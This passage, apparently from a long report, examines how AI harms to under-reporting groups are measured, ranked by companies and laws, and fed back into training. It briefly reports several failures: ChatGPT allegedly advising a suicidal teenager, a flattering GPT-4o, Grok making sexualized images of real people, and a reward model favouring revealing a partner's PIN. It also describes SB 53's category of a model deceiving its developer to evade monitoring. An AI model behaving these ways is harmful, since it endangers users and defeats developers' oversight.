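(One of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425 had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.) The test found groups with a clearly higher risk even when most complaints were unfounded. The less cautious count was not as dependable. With a tolerated factor of 1.6 and mostly unfounded complaints, it raised the alarm after 271 reports on average, but the group it flagged had a true risk only 5% above normal.

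The simulation is a better test of false alarms than of underreporting. Whether people complained depended on their finances, but not on their language, their trust in officials or their awareness of the complaints system. Even the people least likely to complain reported one rejection in ten, which is probably far more than a real system would receive.

### Estimating who stays silent

To correct for silence, an analyst needs to know how often each group reports. Cities face the same problem with fallen trees and broken pavements, since a quiet neighborhood may have few problems or residents who don't call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the difference by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree proves that the tree is there. If many more people then report the same tree,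 residents of that neighborhood report quickly. The estimated rate is

reports after the first ÷ total days during which the city could have received them

where the days for each tree run from its first report until an inspector comes or a fixed period ends. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 100 trees stay on the ground for ten days after the first report. One neighborhood sends 200 further reports and the other sends 50. The rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per tree per day, so a new tree waits on average 5 days for its first report in one neighborhood and 20 in the other.

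The rate also shows how many problems are never reported. If reports arrive independently at a rate of r per day, the chance that a problem lasting T days receives none is e^(−rT). A fallen tree that a neighbor removes after ten days has a 14% chance of going unreported in the first neighborhood and a 61% chance in the second.

Liu and colleagues estimated that New York residents took 2.2 days to first report a hazardous tree in poor condition in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in neighborhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates. Simply counting reports would have misled the city, because the number of reported problems per tree was, if anything, slightly lower where residents reported faster.

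This method needs several independent people to see the same problem. It might work for a deepfake that circulates in public, but not for a chatbot's answer that only one person reads or a loan rejection sent to one phone. Liu and colleagues say the method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment.

Another approach is to check a smaller sample directly. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a study that combined 9.6 million New York complaints with one million ratings by city inspectors. The inspections covered fewer places but didn't depend on who complained, so the researchers could use them to correct for uneven reporting. They too found that richer neighborhoods reported more. An AI developer could have qualified people check a random sample of answers in each language, then compare the failures they find with user complaints.

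Some harms are too private for either method. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw (2024) points out that the same number of reported assaults at a college could result from many assaults that are rarely reported or from few that are often reported. Bradshaw uses national crime statistics to estimate which is more plausible. The results suggest that students reported a growing share of assaults between 2014 and 2019, so a rising count did not necessarily mean more assaults. The same approach could help with sexual deepfakes in schools, but only if someone first ran a good survey of how common they are.

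Public attention affects reporting too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to help separate a real rise in AI harms from a rise in interest. This method helps compare one month with another, but not groups that report at different rates in the same month.

### A complaints system for AI products

Users often notice failures that developers' tests miss. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After the release, users found that it labeled mosques and synagogues as churches. Twitter had also tested its photo-cropping software for bias, but users found that it tended to keep White faces and cut out Black ones.

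Complaints on social media can get AI failures fixed, as when they led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o, but failures that many people experience or find entertaining get more attention. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system instead. People affected by a particular AI product report their experiences, an administrator analyzes the reports together as they arrive, and certain results trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency. Dai, Raji and colleagues found no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

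Analyzing reports together makes a practical difference. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This helps individual customers, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to further enforcement or new laws. By contrast, officials look for patterns in VAERS, the US database of health problems reported after vaccination, and have discovered several side effects that way.

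A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they find, also usually deals with one report at a time. It rewards people who look for flaws, whereas aggregated reporting is meant for anyone who runs into one. A single loan rejection might not qualify as a flaw until an analyst compares it with a thousand others.

Outsiders have already collected users' reports of their experiences with some systems. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation's browser extension RegretsReporter let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported videos, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its software as a result.

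*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first trial of the idea in a large American hospital system. An AI scribe listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the medical notes. Doctors could comment on each note within the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. Only 55 of them left written comments, 467 in total, which is fewer than one per hundred appointments.

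The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used a program to group the rest by subject. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medicines, including misspelled names and wrong doses. The trial showed that even a few comments can reveal these dangerous errors.

The second-largest group, 67 comments on sleep medicine, apparently existed because one sleep specialist commented a great deal. A manager who ranked problems by number of comments would have put sleep medicine near the top, although the scribe may be no worse at it than at cardiology. One doctor, whose specialty the paper doesn't give, wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the results as signs that problems exist, not as measurements of how common they are. Some errors may also go uncounted because doctors correct them without reporting them.

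The trial also collected comments only from doctors. Patients may never see the notes, and patients whose accents led the scribe to make errors had no way to report them through the trial. The researchers sorted the errors by type, not by patient, so the results don't show whether some patients' notes were worse than others'.

### Reading every kind of chat

A developer can analyze conversations directly instead of relying on complaints. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to do this for its Claude models. Clio takes a random sample of all chats, including those that nobody complained about. One model notes the subject and other features of each chat, a program groups similar chats, and another model writes a description of each group. Clio then drops groups with too few chats or accounts, and a model removes descriptions that contain private information.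 Analysts normally see only the descriptions and the size of each group. Processing 100,000 chats cost about $49.

Clio has found failures that no user was likely to report. Anthropic's safety filters often missed sexually explicit content when someone asked Claude to translate it. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés contain many personal details.

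Clio doesn't depend on reporting, so it doesn't miss a group just because its members don't report harm. But it analyzes only what is in the chat. If Claude gave a Swahili-speaking mother the wrong dose of fever medicine, the chat might look like any other helpful conversation about a sick child. The rejected job applicant has no chat to analyze, because the recruiter was the user. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is also unsuitable for finding rare failures, because it looks for patterns across many chats.

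Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. This is a step toward independent checking, but the researchers could not read the chats, so they had trouble noticing when Claude misclassified them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every chat, Claude will find one even when nothing went wrong. The pilot left out business customers and people who reach Claude through another company's product.

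### False reports, campaigns and privacy

People can file false reports, often in good faith. For example, a rejected applicant can't know whether the software discriminated or a better-qualified person applied. These scattered mistakes do little damage if all groups make them about equally often, but organized campaigns of false reports can distort the results.

A campaign of false reports can make a group look harmed or hide a real harm. If a group is 5% of users and filed 50 of 1,000 reports, 60 false reports in its name would raise its share of reports to 10.4%, more than twice its share of users. If a group is 10% of users and filed 180 of 1,000 reports, another 1,000 false reports in other people's names would cut its share from 18% to 9%, and it would no longer appear over-represented. The sequential tests don't prevent either problem, because they only account for chance variation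 in the reports.

An administrator can ask for evidence such as a chat transcript, check a random sample of reports, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. Each of these takes effort, and demanding evidence may discourage honest people from reporting. The shopkeeper, for example, has no transcript to send, because her phone shows only that the lender turned her down.

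Privacy is harder to reconcile with finding small groups. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies, which makes it harder to identify anyone. But a problem in one of every 5,000 chats would appear only 50 times in a sample of 250,000, and a minimum of 100 users would hide it. (Anthropic's own safety investigations don't apply such minimums, and can trace results back to accounts.)

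The protection may still be too weak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio with invented medical chats and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of them. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London could not identify any user in the data from Anthropic's pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not rule out their kind of attack. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical.

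Reporting systems face the same conflict because they can only compare groups if people say which group they belong to. Leaving race out of vaccine reports protects patients' privacy, but then nobody can use the reports to find racial differences. An administrator could make the question about race voluntary, store the answers separately and publish results only for large groups, while still testing small ones internally. But people who distrust the authorities would probably be the least likely to answer, so groups with many such people would again seem to have fewer problems than they do.

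## How companies and laws rank known harms

When a developer learns about a harm, it has to decide whether to fix it before other known harms. Laws influence that decision by requiring companies to report certain incidents. But California and New York require reports only for very large harms and a few rare kinds of accident, so companies rank most harms by their own rules.

### What goes into a ranking

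Companies rarely publish their rules for ranking known harms. A manager who ranks repairs usually considers how badly a failure hurts people, how many it hurts, how sure the company is that the failure is real, and what the repair would cost. The manager may also consider whether victims or regulators could sue, and how much the company earns from the affected customers.

A company that only wanted to prevent as much harm as its budget allowed would rank repairs by

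(people harmed × harm per person × probability that the failure is real × share of the harm that the repair prevents) ÷ cost of the repair

Legal exposure and market value don't appear in this formula because they measure what a failure costs the company. They can still help victims, since the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to address injuries it might otherwise ignore. But they help most in rich countries where people can find a lawyer.

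When few members of a group report a harm, the formula lowers the repair's score twice, because the company counts fewer victims and is less sure that the failure is real. If the company counts only a tenth of the victims of a real failure and thinks there is a 50% chance that the failure exists, the repair scores a twentieth of what it should. Those two reductions come from missing evidence, but the repair may also really cost twice as much if the company has to hire translators, which would halve the score again.

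In another invented example, a company receives 400 reports of harm A and 40 of harm B. One in ten victims of harm A reports it, but only one in 200 victims of harm B does. Dividing the reports by the reporting rate gives 4,000 victims of harm A and 8,000 of harm B.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 400 | 40 |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Estimated victims | 4,000 | 8,000 |
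| Cost of repair | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Victims helped per $1,000 | 40 | 27 |

A manager who ranked harms by number of reports would treat harm A as ten times as common as harm B, although harm A has half as many victims. A correction for underreporting is only as accurate as the estimated reporting rate. If one in 100 victims of harm B reported it, the two harms would have the same number of victims, and if one in 50 did, harm B would have only 2,000. Chance adds less uncertainty here. With 40 reports, harm B would have roughly 5,500 to 10,500 victims if the reporting rate is right.

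The last row shows that a company can know the true numbers and still have a good reason to repair harm A first. If both harms are equally severe and both repairs work completely, repairing harm A helps more people per dollar. That reasoning can be challenged, but it doesn't depend on who complained.

### What California and New York count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds:

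- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

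A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

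The law sets no minimum number of victims for stolen weights or loss of control. It doesn't define loss of control, but a chatbot telling a parent the wrong dose of medicine probably wouldn't qualify. Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations probably wouldn't count either, because they wouldn't form a single incident and encouraging suicide isn't one of the model behaviors the law lists. Loan software that rejects thousands of people because of their ethnicity usually falls outside the law because it is far too small to be a frontier model.

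Late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definitions and 24-hour rule, but its general deadline is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that it did. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a company that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

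Members of the public can report incidents in both California and New York. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires it to include the victims' language, age or country. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and officials will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

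There is a good case for high thresholds, since an emergency office that received a report of every bad chatbot answer might overlook a stolen model. California's legislature also wanted warnings about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. But the thresholds leave out harms that build up slowly. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told Booth that privacy problems, misinformation and lost rights are less obvious in any one incident but add up to significant harm.

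### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a copy of the law, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
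- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and this can apply even if only one person was harmed. Providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days if it disrupted critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", an unlawful practice that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A harm that affects a few people in each of many countries could therefore fall under the two-day limit.

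The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among high-risk uses. If loan software rejected a European shopkeeper because of her ethnicity, the rejection could therefore count as a serious incident. The provider would still have to learn about her case and find at least a reasonable likelihood that its software was responsible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the definition of a serious incident is also hard to apply because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

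The reporting rule has applied since August 2, 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. In July, the European Union postponed most of those rules, including the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Even then, the rules won't cover older systems unless their designs change significantly, although older systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

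Large chatbots come under a separate rule. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty began in August 2025, and the EU could enforce it from August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

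The table applies the definitions to five invented cases. All five happen where the law applies, and the chatbots run on models large enough for the law to cover.

| Case | Reportable in California and New York? | Reportable in the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot's wrong dose kills one child | Probably not | Probably |
| Sixty people kill themselves after a chatbot encourages them in separate conversations | Probably not | Probably |
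| Loan software rejects 5,000 people because of their ethnicity | No | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply |
| A chatbot gives worse answers in Hausa for years, but nobody can trace an injury to them | No | Probably not |
| A model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk without hurting anyone | Yes | Probably not |

The EU's rules cover more of the harms that affect small groups, but Article 73 requires providers to report an incident to the member states where it occurred. If loan software used in the EU also rejects a shopkeeper in Nigeria, the article doesn't require the provider to notify any European authority.

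### Facebook's working hours

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021. The documents give an unusually direct view of how the company divided its safety work between countries. Facebook used software to choose what people saw and to help find false posts, but much of the work still required people.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labeling or removing false and misleading information, and that only 13% of those hours went to content from outside the United States. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that 87% of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation was for the United States, although North Americans made up only about 10% of daily users. If those figures are comparable, Facebook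 spent about 60 times as much of this time per user in the United States as elsewhere.

A Facebook spokesman told The New York Times that the figures were incomplete because they left out outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The United States also held a presidential election in 2020. Both points probably make the true imbalance smaller than 60 to 1, but they would have to account for a great many hours to eliminate it.

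Market value is one possible explanation for the division of hours. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook reported revenue per user of about $54 in the United States and Canada and about $4 in Asia and the Pacific. Political pressure is another possible explanation, since American lawmakers had criticized the company for years over false election stories. The division fits both explanations equally well.

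Facebook ranked countries by more than revenue. The Verge reported in October 2021 that for election work, Facebook had put Brazil and India in its top tier with the United States. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, then 22 others. In the remaining countries, Facebook would generally intervene only if a moderator passed a problem up to the company. This rule makes help depend on moderators who understand the local language, so countries at the bottom of the list could easily stay there for lack of evidence.

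### OpenAI's mental-health tests

OpenAI's work on mental health shows how a company can weigh severity against frequency. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025) described emotional dependency and mental distress as very important but hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. OpenAI was already consulting clinicians about how to define and test for these problems.

Later that month, the family of Adam Raine, who had died in April at age 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to commit suicide (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. On October 27, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

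Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6 over suicides and delusions that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT (Tech Justice Law Project, *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the suits were on behalf of six adults and one teenager.

The November lawsuits came too late to have caused the new tests, though OpenAI might have known about some of the cases earlier. The Raine lawsuit may have sped up the work, but OpenAI had announced its plans almost three weeks before the suit. The company had also long tested its models for suicide and self-harm, so the Raine case doesn't show that a missing category delayed a fix. But a test can cover a subject and still leave out an important setting, such as long conversations. *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things OpenAI needed to improve, and the company later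 built a separate test of such conversations.

OpenAI wrote that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental-health emergencies with severe symptoms. It estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of them and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. That is 70,000 and 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Ranking by percentage alone would have put both problems near the bottom, despite the number of people involved.

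The next table, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives the share of answers that did not break the company's rules. The mental-health and emotional-reliance tests were new, and OpenAI later tested the August version of the model on them.

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
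| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The largest gains came on the two subjects that OpenAI had just started to measure this way, which fits the pattern in the face-analysis audits. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low. The share of bad answers fell by about 90% in the mental-health test, while OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real conversations. The two measures differ somewhat, which may explain part of the gap, but the model may also have improved more on the kinds of cases its developers had studied.

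OpenAI did not publish which languages or ages the new tests covered. The August system card describes the wider collection they belong to as covering "multiple languages" but doesn't name any, and the October results aren't broken down by language or age. More than 170 clinicians contributed, from a network whose members had practiced in 60 countries. That breadth is useful for writing guidelines, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal person writing in Swahili, for example.

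The lack of results by age is especially surprising because the first lawsuit concerned a 16-year-old, and OpenAI had also announced stronger protections for teenagers in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company may have separate results for teenagers, but parents can't tell from an average over all ages whether the repair worked for teenagers.

### Grok's limits by country

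After the scandal over sexualized images, xAI limited Grok in stages. It first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but this did little for a woman whose harasser was willing to pay. In mid-January 2026, the social network X announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block applied to everyone who used the Grok account on X, including subscribers.

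X announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where this was illegal. The limits therefore varied by country according to legal exposure rather than the harm to the person pictured. The block also depends on the location of the user making the image, so if making such images were illegal in a woman's country, a user elsewhere could still make one of her.

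Governments were also tightening the law. Britain's technology secretary announced plans to bring into force a law against creating sexualized images without consent. The EU amended the AI Act to ban, from December 2, 2026, systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A developer breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards.

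The EU's ban has no minimum number of victims, unlike California's definition of a catastrophic risk. It also makes developers responsible for correcting misuse that people report to them, which could help someone who has never used the system. Bikini pictures may fall outside the ban, because an edit counts only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters a sexually explicit act.

### Whether severity should come first

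Some risks may deserve priority regardless of which populations are measured. An engineered virus would threaten people whether or not a benchmark included their language, and it would probably kill more people in countries with few hospitals. A developer also can't wait for reports of such a disaster before repairing the model. On this view, the high thresholds in the California and New York laws focus attention on harms that nobody can undo.

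If a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A developer that could either remove this risk or, at the same cost, fix a failure that kills 300 people a year would save more lives on average by removing the risk.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to GPT-5. Because the possible harm was so large, it switched on safeguards against biological weapons without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the document describing those safeguards, OpenAI said it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency.

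Critics can reply that severity estimates also depend on who supplied the evidence. In the example, a panel that put the chance at 1 in a million would reduce the expected toll to 100 deaths, and the ranking would reverse. Nobody can check such a small probability against a record of past accidents, so the estimate depends heavily on which experts a company asks. Outsiders may not know how serious even an ordinary harm is. An American reviewer might see a caste insult as rude, while a Dalit employee knows that it can end a career. Even OpenAI's expert clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of the answers they judged.

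This reply is much stronger for insults and bad advice than for pandemics. People don't need a representative panel to agree that 100 million deaths would be terrible, and if the probability is uncertain, the risk could be higher than estimated as well as lower. But severity does little to help a developer rank the many harms that fall far short of catastrophe, which include most of the harms to Hausa speakers, Dalits and rejected borrowers.

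Prioritizing the most severe harms also doesn't justify testing only in English, because someone who wants to build a weapon can ask for help in any language the model understands. If safeguards work in English but fail in Yoruba, as they sometimes did in Gaikwad's small test, the failure endangers English speakers too.

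## How measurements feed back into training

After a company decides which failures to fix, it usually retrains the model, and much of the new training data comes from the raters, users and tests that revealed those failures. People in a group that the measurements missed are then also missing from that data. If the new model serves them worse, some may stop using it and provide even less data for the next model.

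### Three routes into the training data

Raters provide the first route. A rater compares two answers, and a reward model, a program that scores answers, learns to predict which one the rater will prefer. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers answer 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Engineers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. This route takes in the choices of the people the company hired. Users and bystanders have no influence unless they also work as raters.

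Training can exaggerate the majority's taste. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, so that the scores differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard result for a model trained on such scores:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β is how strongly the training favors high scores. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before, it will give answer A 70% of the time when β is 1, but almost 99% of the time when β is 5. Three raters in ten can therefore lose nearly all their influence even though the reward model recorded their preferences correctly. (A majority vote among raters can remove their view even earlier.)

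The second route uses ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the hearts that people give its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, and these cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. If a group sends 10% of all messages but gives hearts a quarter as often as everyone else, it supplies only 2.7% of the hearts. The model then has few examples from which to learn what that group likes, and people who have stopped using the chatbot supply no hearts.

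Failures found in tests are the third route into training. Engineers pair a prompt that produced a bad answer with a better answer and add both to the training data. Meta's safety training used a curated set of hostile prompts and the judgments of expert raters. This method adds only what attackers tried and raters recognized as harmful, so a Hausa euphemism that neither group knew stays out of the data.

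### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled what happens when a company keeps retraining a system on data from its current users. The number of users in group k changes from one round to the next according to

nₖ(t + 1) = nₖ(t) × s(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

where n is the number of users, R is the average error the system makes for them, s is the share who stay, and b is the number of newcomers. The share who stay falls as the error rises. A group's share of the training data is its n divided by the total, and each new model minimizes the average error over all the data.

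Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users per round and lose a share of their users equal to the model's error rate for that group. A group stops growing when as many users leave as arrive, which happens when its size equals 1,000 divided by its error rate. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users, so the second group supplies a third of the data although it makes up half of the newcomers. If the next model, trained on that data, has error rates of 8% and 30%, the groups move toward 12,500 and 3,333 users, and the second group's share falls to 21%.

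A system can become unfair even if it starts by treating both groups equally. In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses a single number for everyone, and the ideal number is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. Each group's error, R, is the squared distance between the chosen number and its ideal, and the share of the group that stays is e^(−R). When the groups are the same size, the best average choice is 0, which suits both equally well. If chance raises the first group's share to 51%, the best choice moves to 0.02, and by the next round that group's share is about 51.1%. Its lead grows by roughly a tenth per round at first, and eventually it supplies nearly all the data.

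This outcome depends on a conflict between the groups, where improving the model for one makes it worse for the other. Without that conflict, a small lead won't necessarily grow. Large language models can probably learn to serve many groups at once, so the conflict may be milder for them than in an example where one number has to suit everybody.

Training to minimize the worst-off group's error can break the loop because the model no longer depends on the groups' shares. In the example, the number that minimizes the larger error is 0, whether the split is 50/50 or 90/10. A group that shrinks by chance gets the same service as before, so it has no new reason to leave.

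Companies often don't know which users belong to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore ignore every example whose error is below a threshold η and minimize the average of

(error − η)²

over the rest, counting the ignored examples as zero. A badly served group has many examples above the threshold, so it affects the training even if it is small. The researchers prove that if the errors stay low enough, no group's share of the data falls below a chosen minimum. One drawback is that spam and wrongly labeled examples also produce large errors, so the method can mistake them for a neglected minority.

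The researchers also tried the method on an autocomplete program. They paid people to copy tweets in African American English or standard English with the program's help, then asked whether they would keep using it. With ordinary training, about 70% of those copying the African American English tweets said yes. With the new method, about 85% did, while the figure for standard English fell slightly. The researchers assigned the dialects and simulated all the later rounds, so they measured stated intentions but did not observe anyone leave.

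### When testers return to familiar ground

A different loop can arise when past findings determine where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two districts each day. The chance of visiting a district equals its share of recorded crimes, and the officer records any crime found there.

The same model can describe a developer that tests a chatbot in English and Swahili. Suppose the developer has 70 English failures and 30 Swahili ones on file, and the chatbot actually fails on 10% of prompts in both languages. Testers choose the language of each new prompt in proportion to the file, so the next failure they find will be in English with a probability of 0.7. The expected English share of the file after that failure is

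(70 + 0.7) / 101 = 0.7

The calculation gives the same result after every further failure. In any single run, the share drifts by chance and usually settles within about nine points of 70%, but it has no tendency to move toward 50%. A manager who looks at the next 1,000 failures will find that about 700 are in English and may conclude that the original split was right.

If the failure rates differ even slightly, all the effort eventually goes to the group with the higher rate, but this can take a very long time. With rates of 10% in English and 11% in Swahili, the number of recorded English failures would have to grow about 4,800-fold before the Swahili failures caught up. With rates of 4% in English and 40% in Swahili, they would catch up after about 50 more failures.

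In these cases the extra attention goes to the worse-served language, which helps its speakers, at least until testers abandon English altogether. The worse-served language is more likely to be neglected if testers miss some failures. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10% of English prompts and 20% of Swahili ones, but testers notice 90% of the English failures and only 30% of the Swahili ones. They find failures in 9% of English tests and 6% of Swahili tests, so testing effort increasingly shifts to English even though Swahili speakers get bad answers twice as often.

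As with policing, failures are recorded only where someone looks for them, and more testing finds more failures even if the true rate is the same everywhere. But the policing model treats crime rates as fixed, whereas engineers repair the failures they find. As English failures become rarer, testers find fewer of them and have a reason to test other languages. Developers can also run automated tests in fifty languages on the same day, so they don't have to choose one language at a time.

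Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by giving less weight to discoveries made in places where more effort was spent looking. A developer can do this by dividing the number of failures in each language by the number of prompts tested. Seventy failures in 700 English prompts and 30 in 300 Swahili prompts both give a rate of 10%. This correction takes little work, but it doesn't help with languages nobody has tested or failures that testers didn't recognize.

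Outside reports can also weaken the loop. If the developer gives users' reports the same weight as its own discoveries, and both are accurate, the group with the 10% failure rate gets 46% of the effort under the model's formula, close to its correct share of 48%. But reporting rates often differ. If both languages have the same failure rate but English speakers file five times as many reports, English's share of the effort settles at 83%, whatever the starting split.

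### Whose preferences reward models carry

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose views reward models favor by having seven open models score the possible answers to American opinion polls. The scores came closest to the answers of people from the South with less formal education. Ranking 60 social groups by how closely their answers matched each model's scores gave a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

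This result is hard to trace to the raters. A model that gives similar scores to every answer looks closest to groups whose members are evenly divided, which may be why groups with more extreme political views ranked low. The study also found that instructing the models to favor a particular group did not remove their biases.

The evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in standard English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. All 17 picked the better answer less often in the translated version, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in the translated version it scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher.

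All 17 models also favored standard English over the translations. But when the researchers used pairs of human-written texts, 11 models leaned toward African American English, two of them only negligibly. Awkward translations may therefore explain part of the bias. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a newer test of ten reward models, found small preferences that changed direction with the task. On average, the models favored standard English in algorithm problems and African American English in logic and planning.

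A reward model's values come partly from raters and partly from the existing language model that developers usually build it from. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of this base model has lasting effects. When they asked for the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to rank words like "freedom" higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which tended to rank words like "love" higher. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical. If a company hired a more varied panel of raters, its reward model would therefore still inherit some values from the text its base model had learned.

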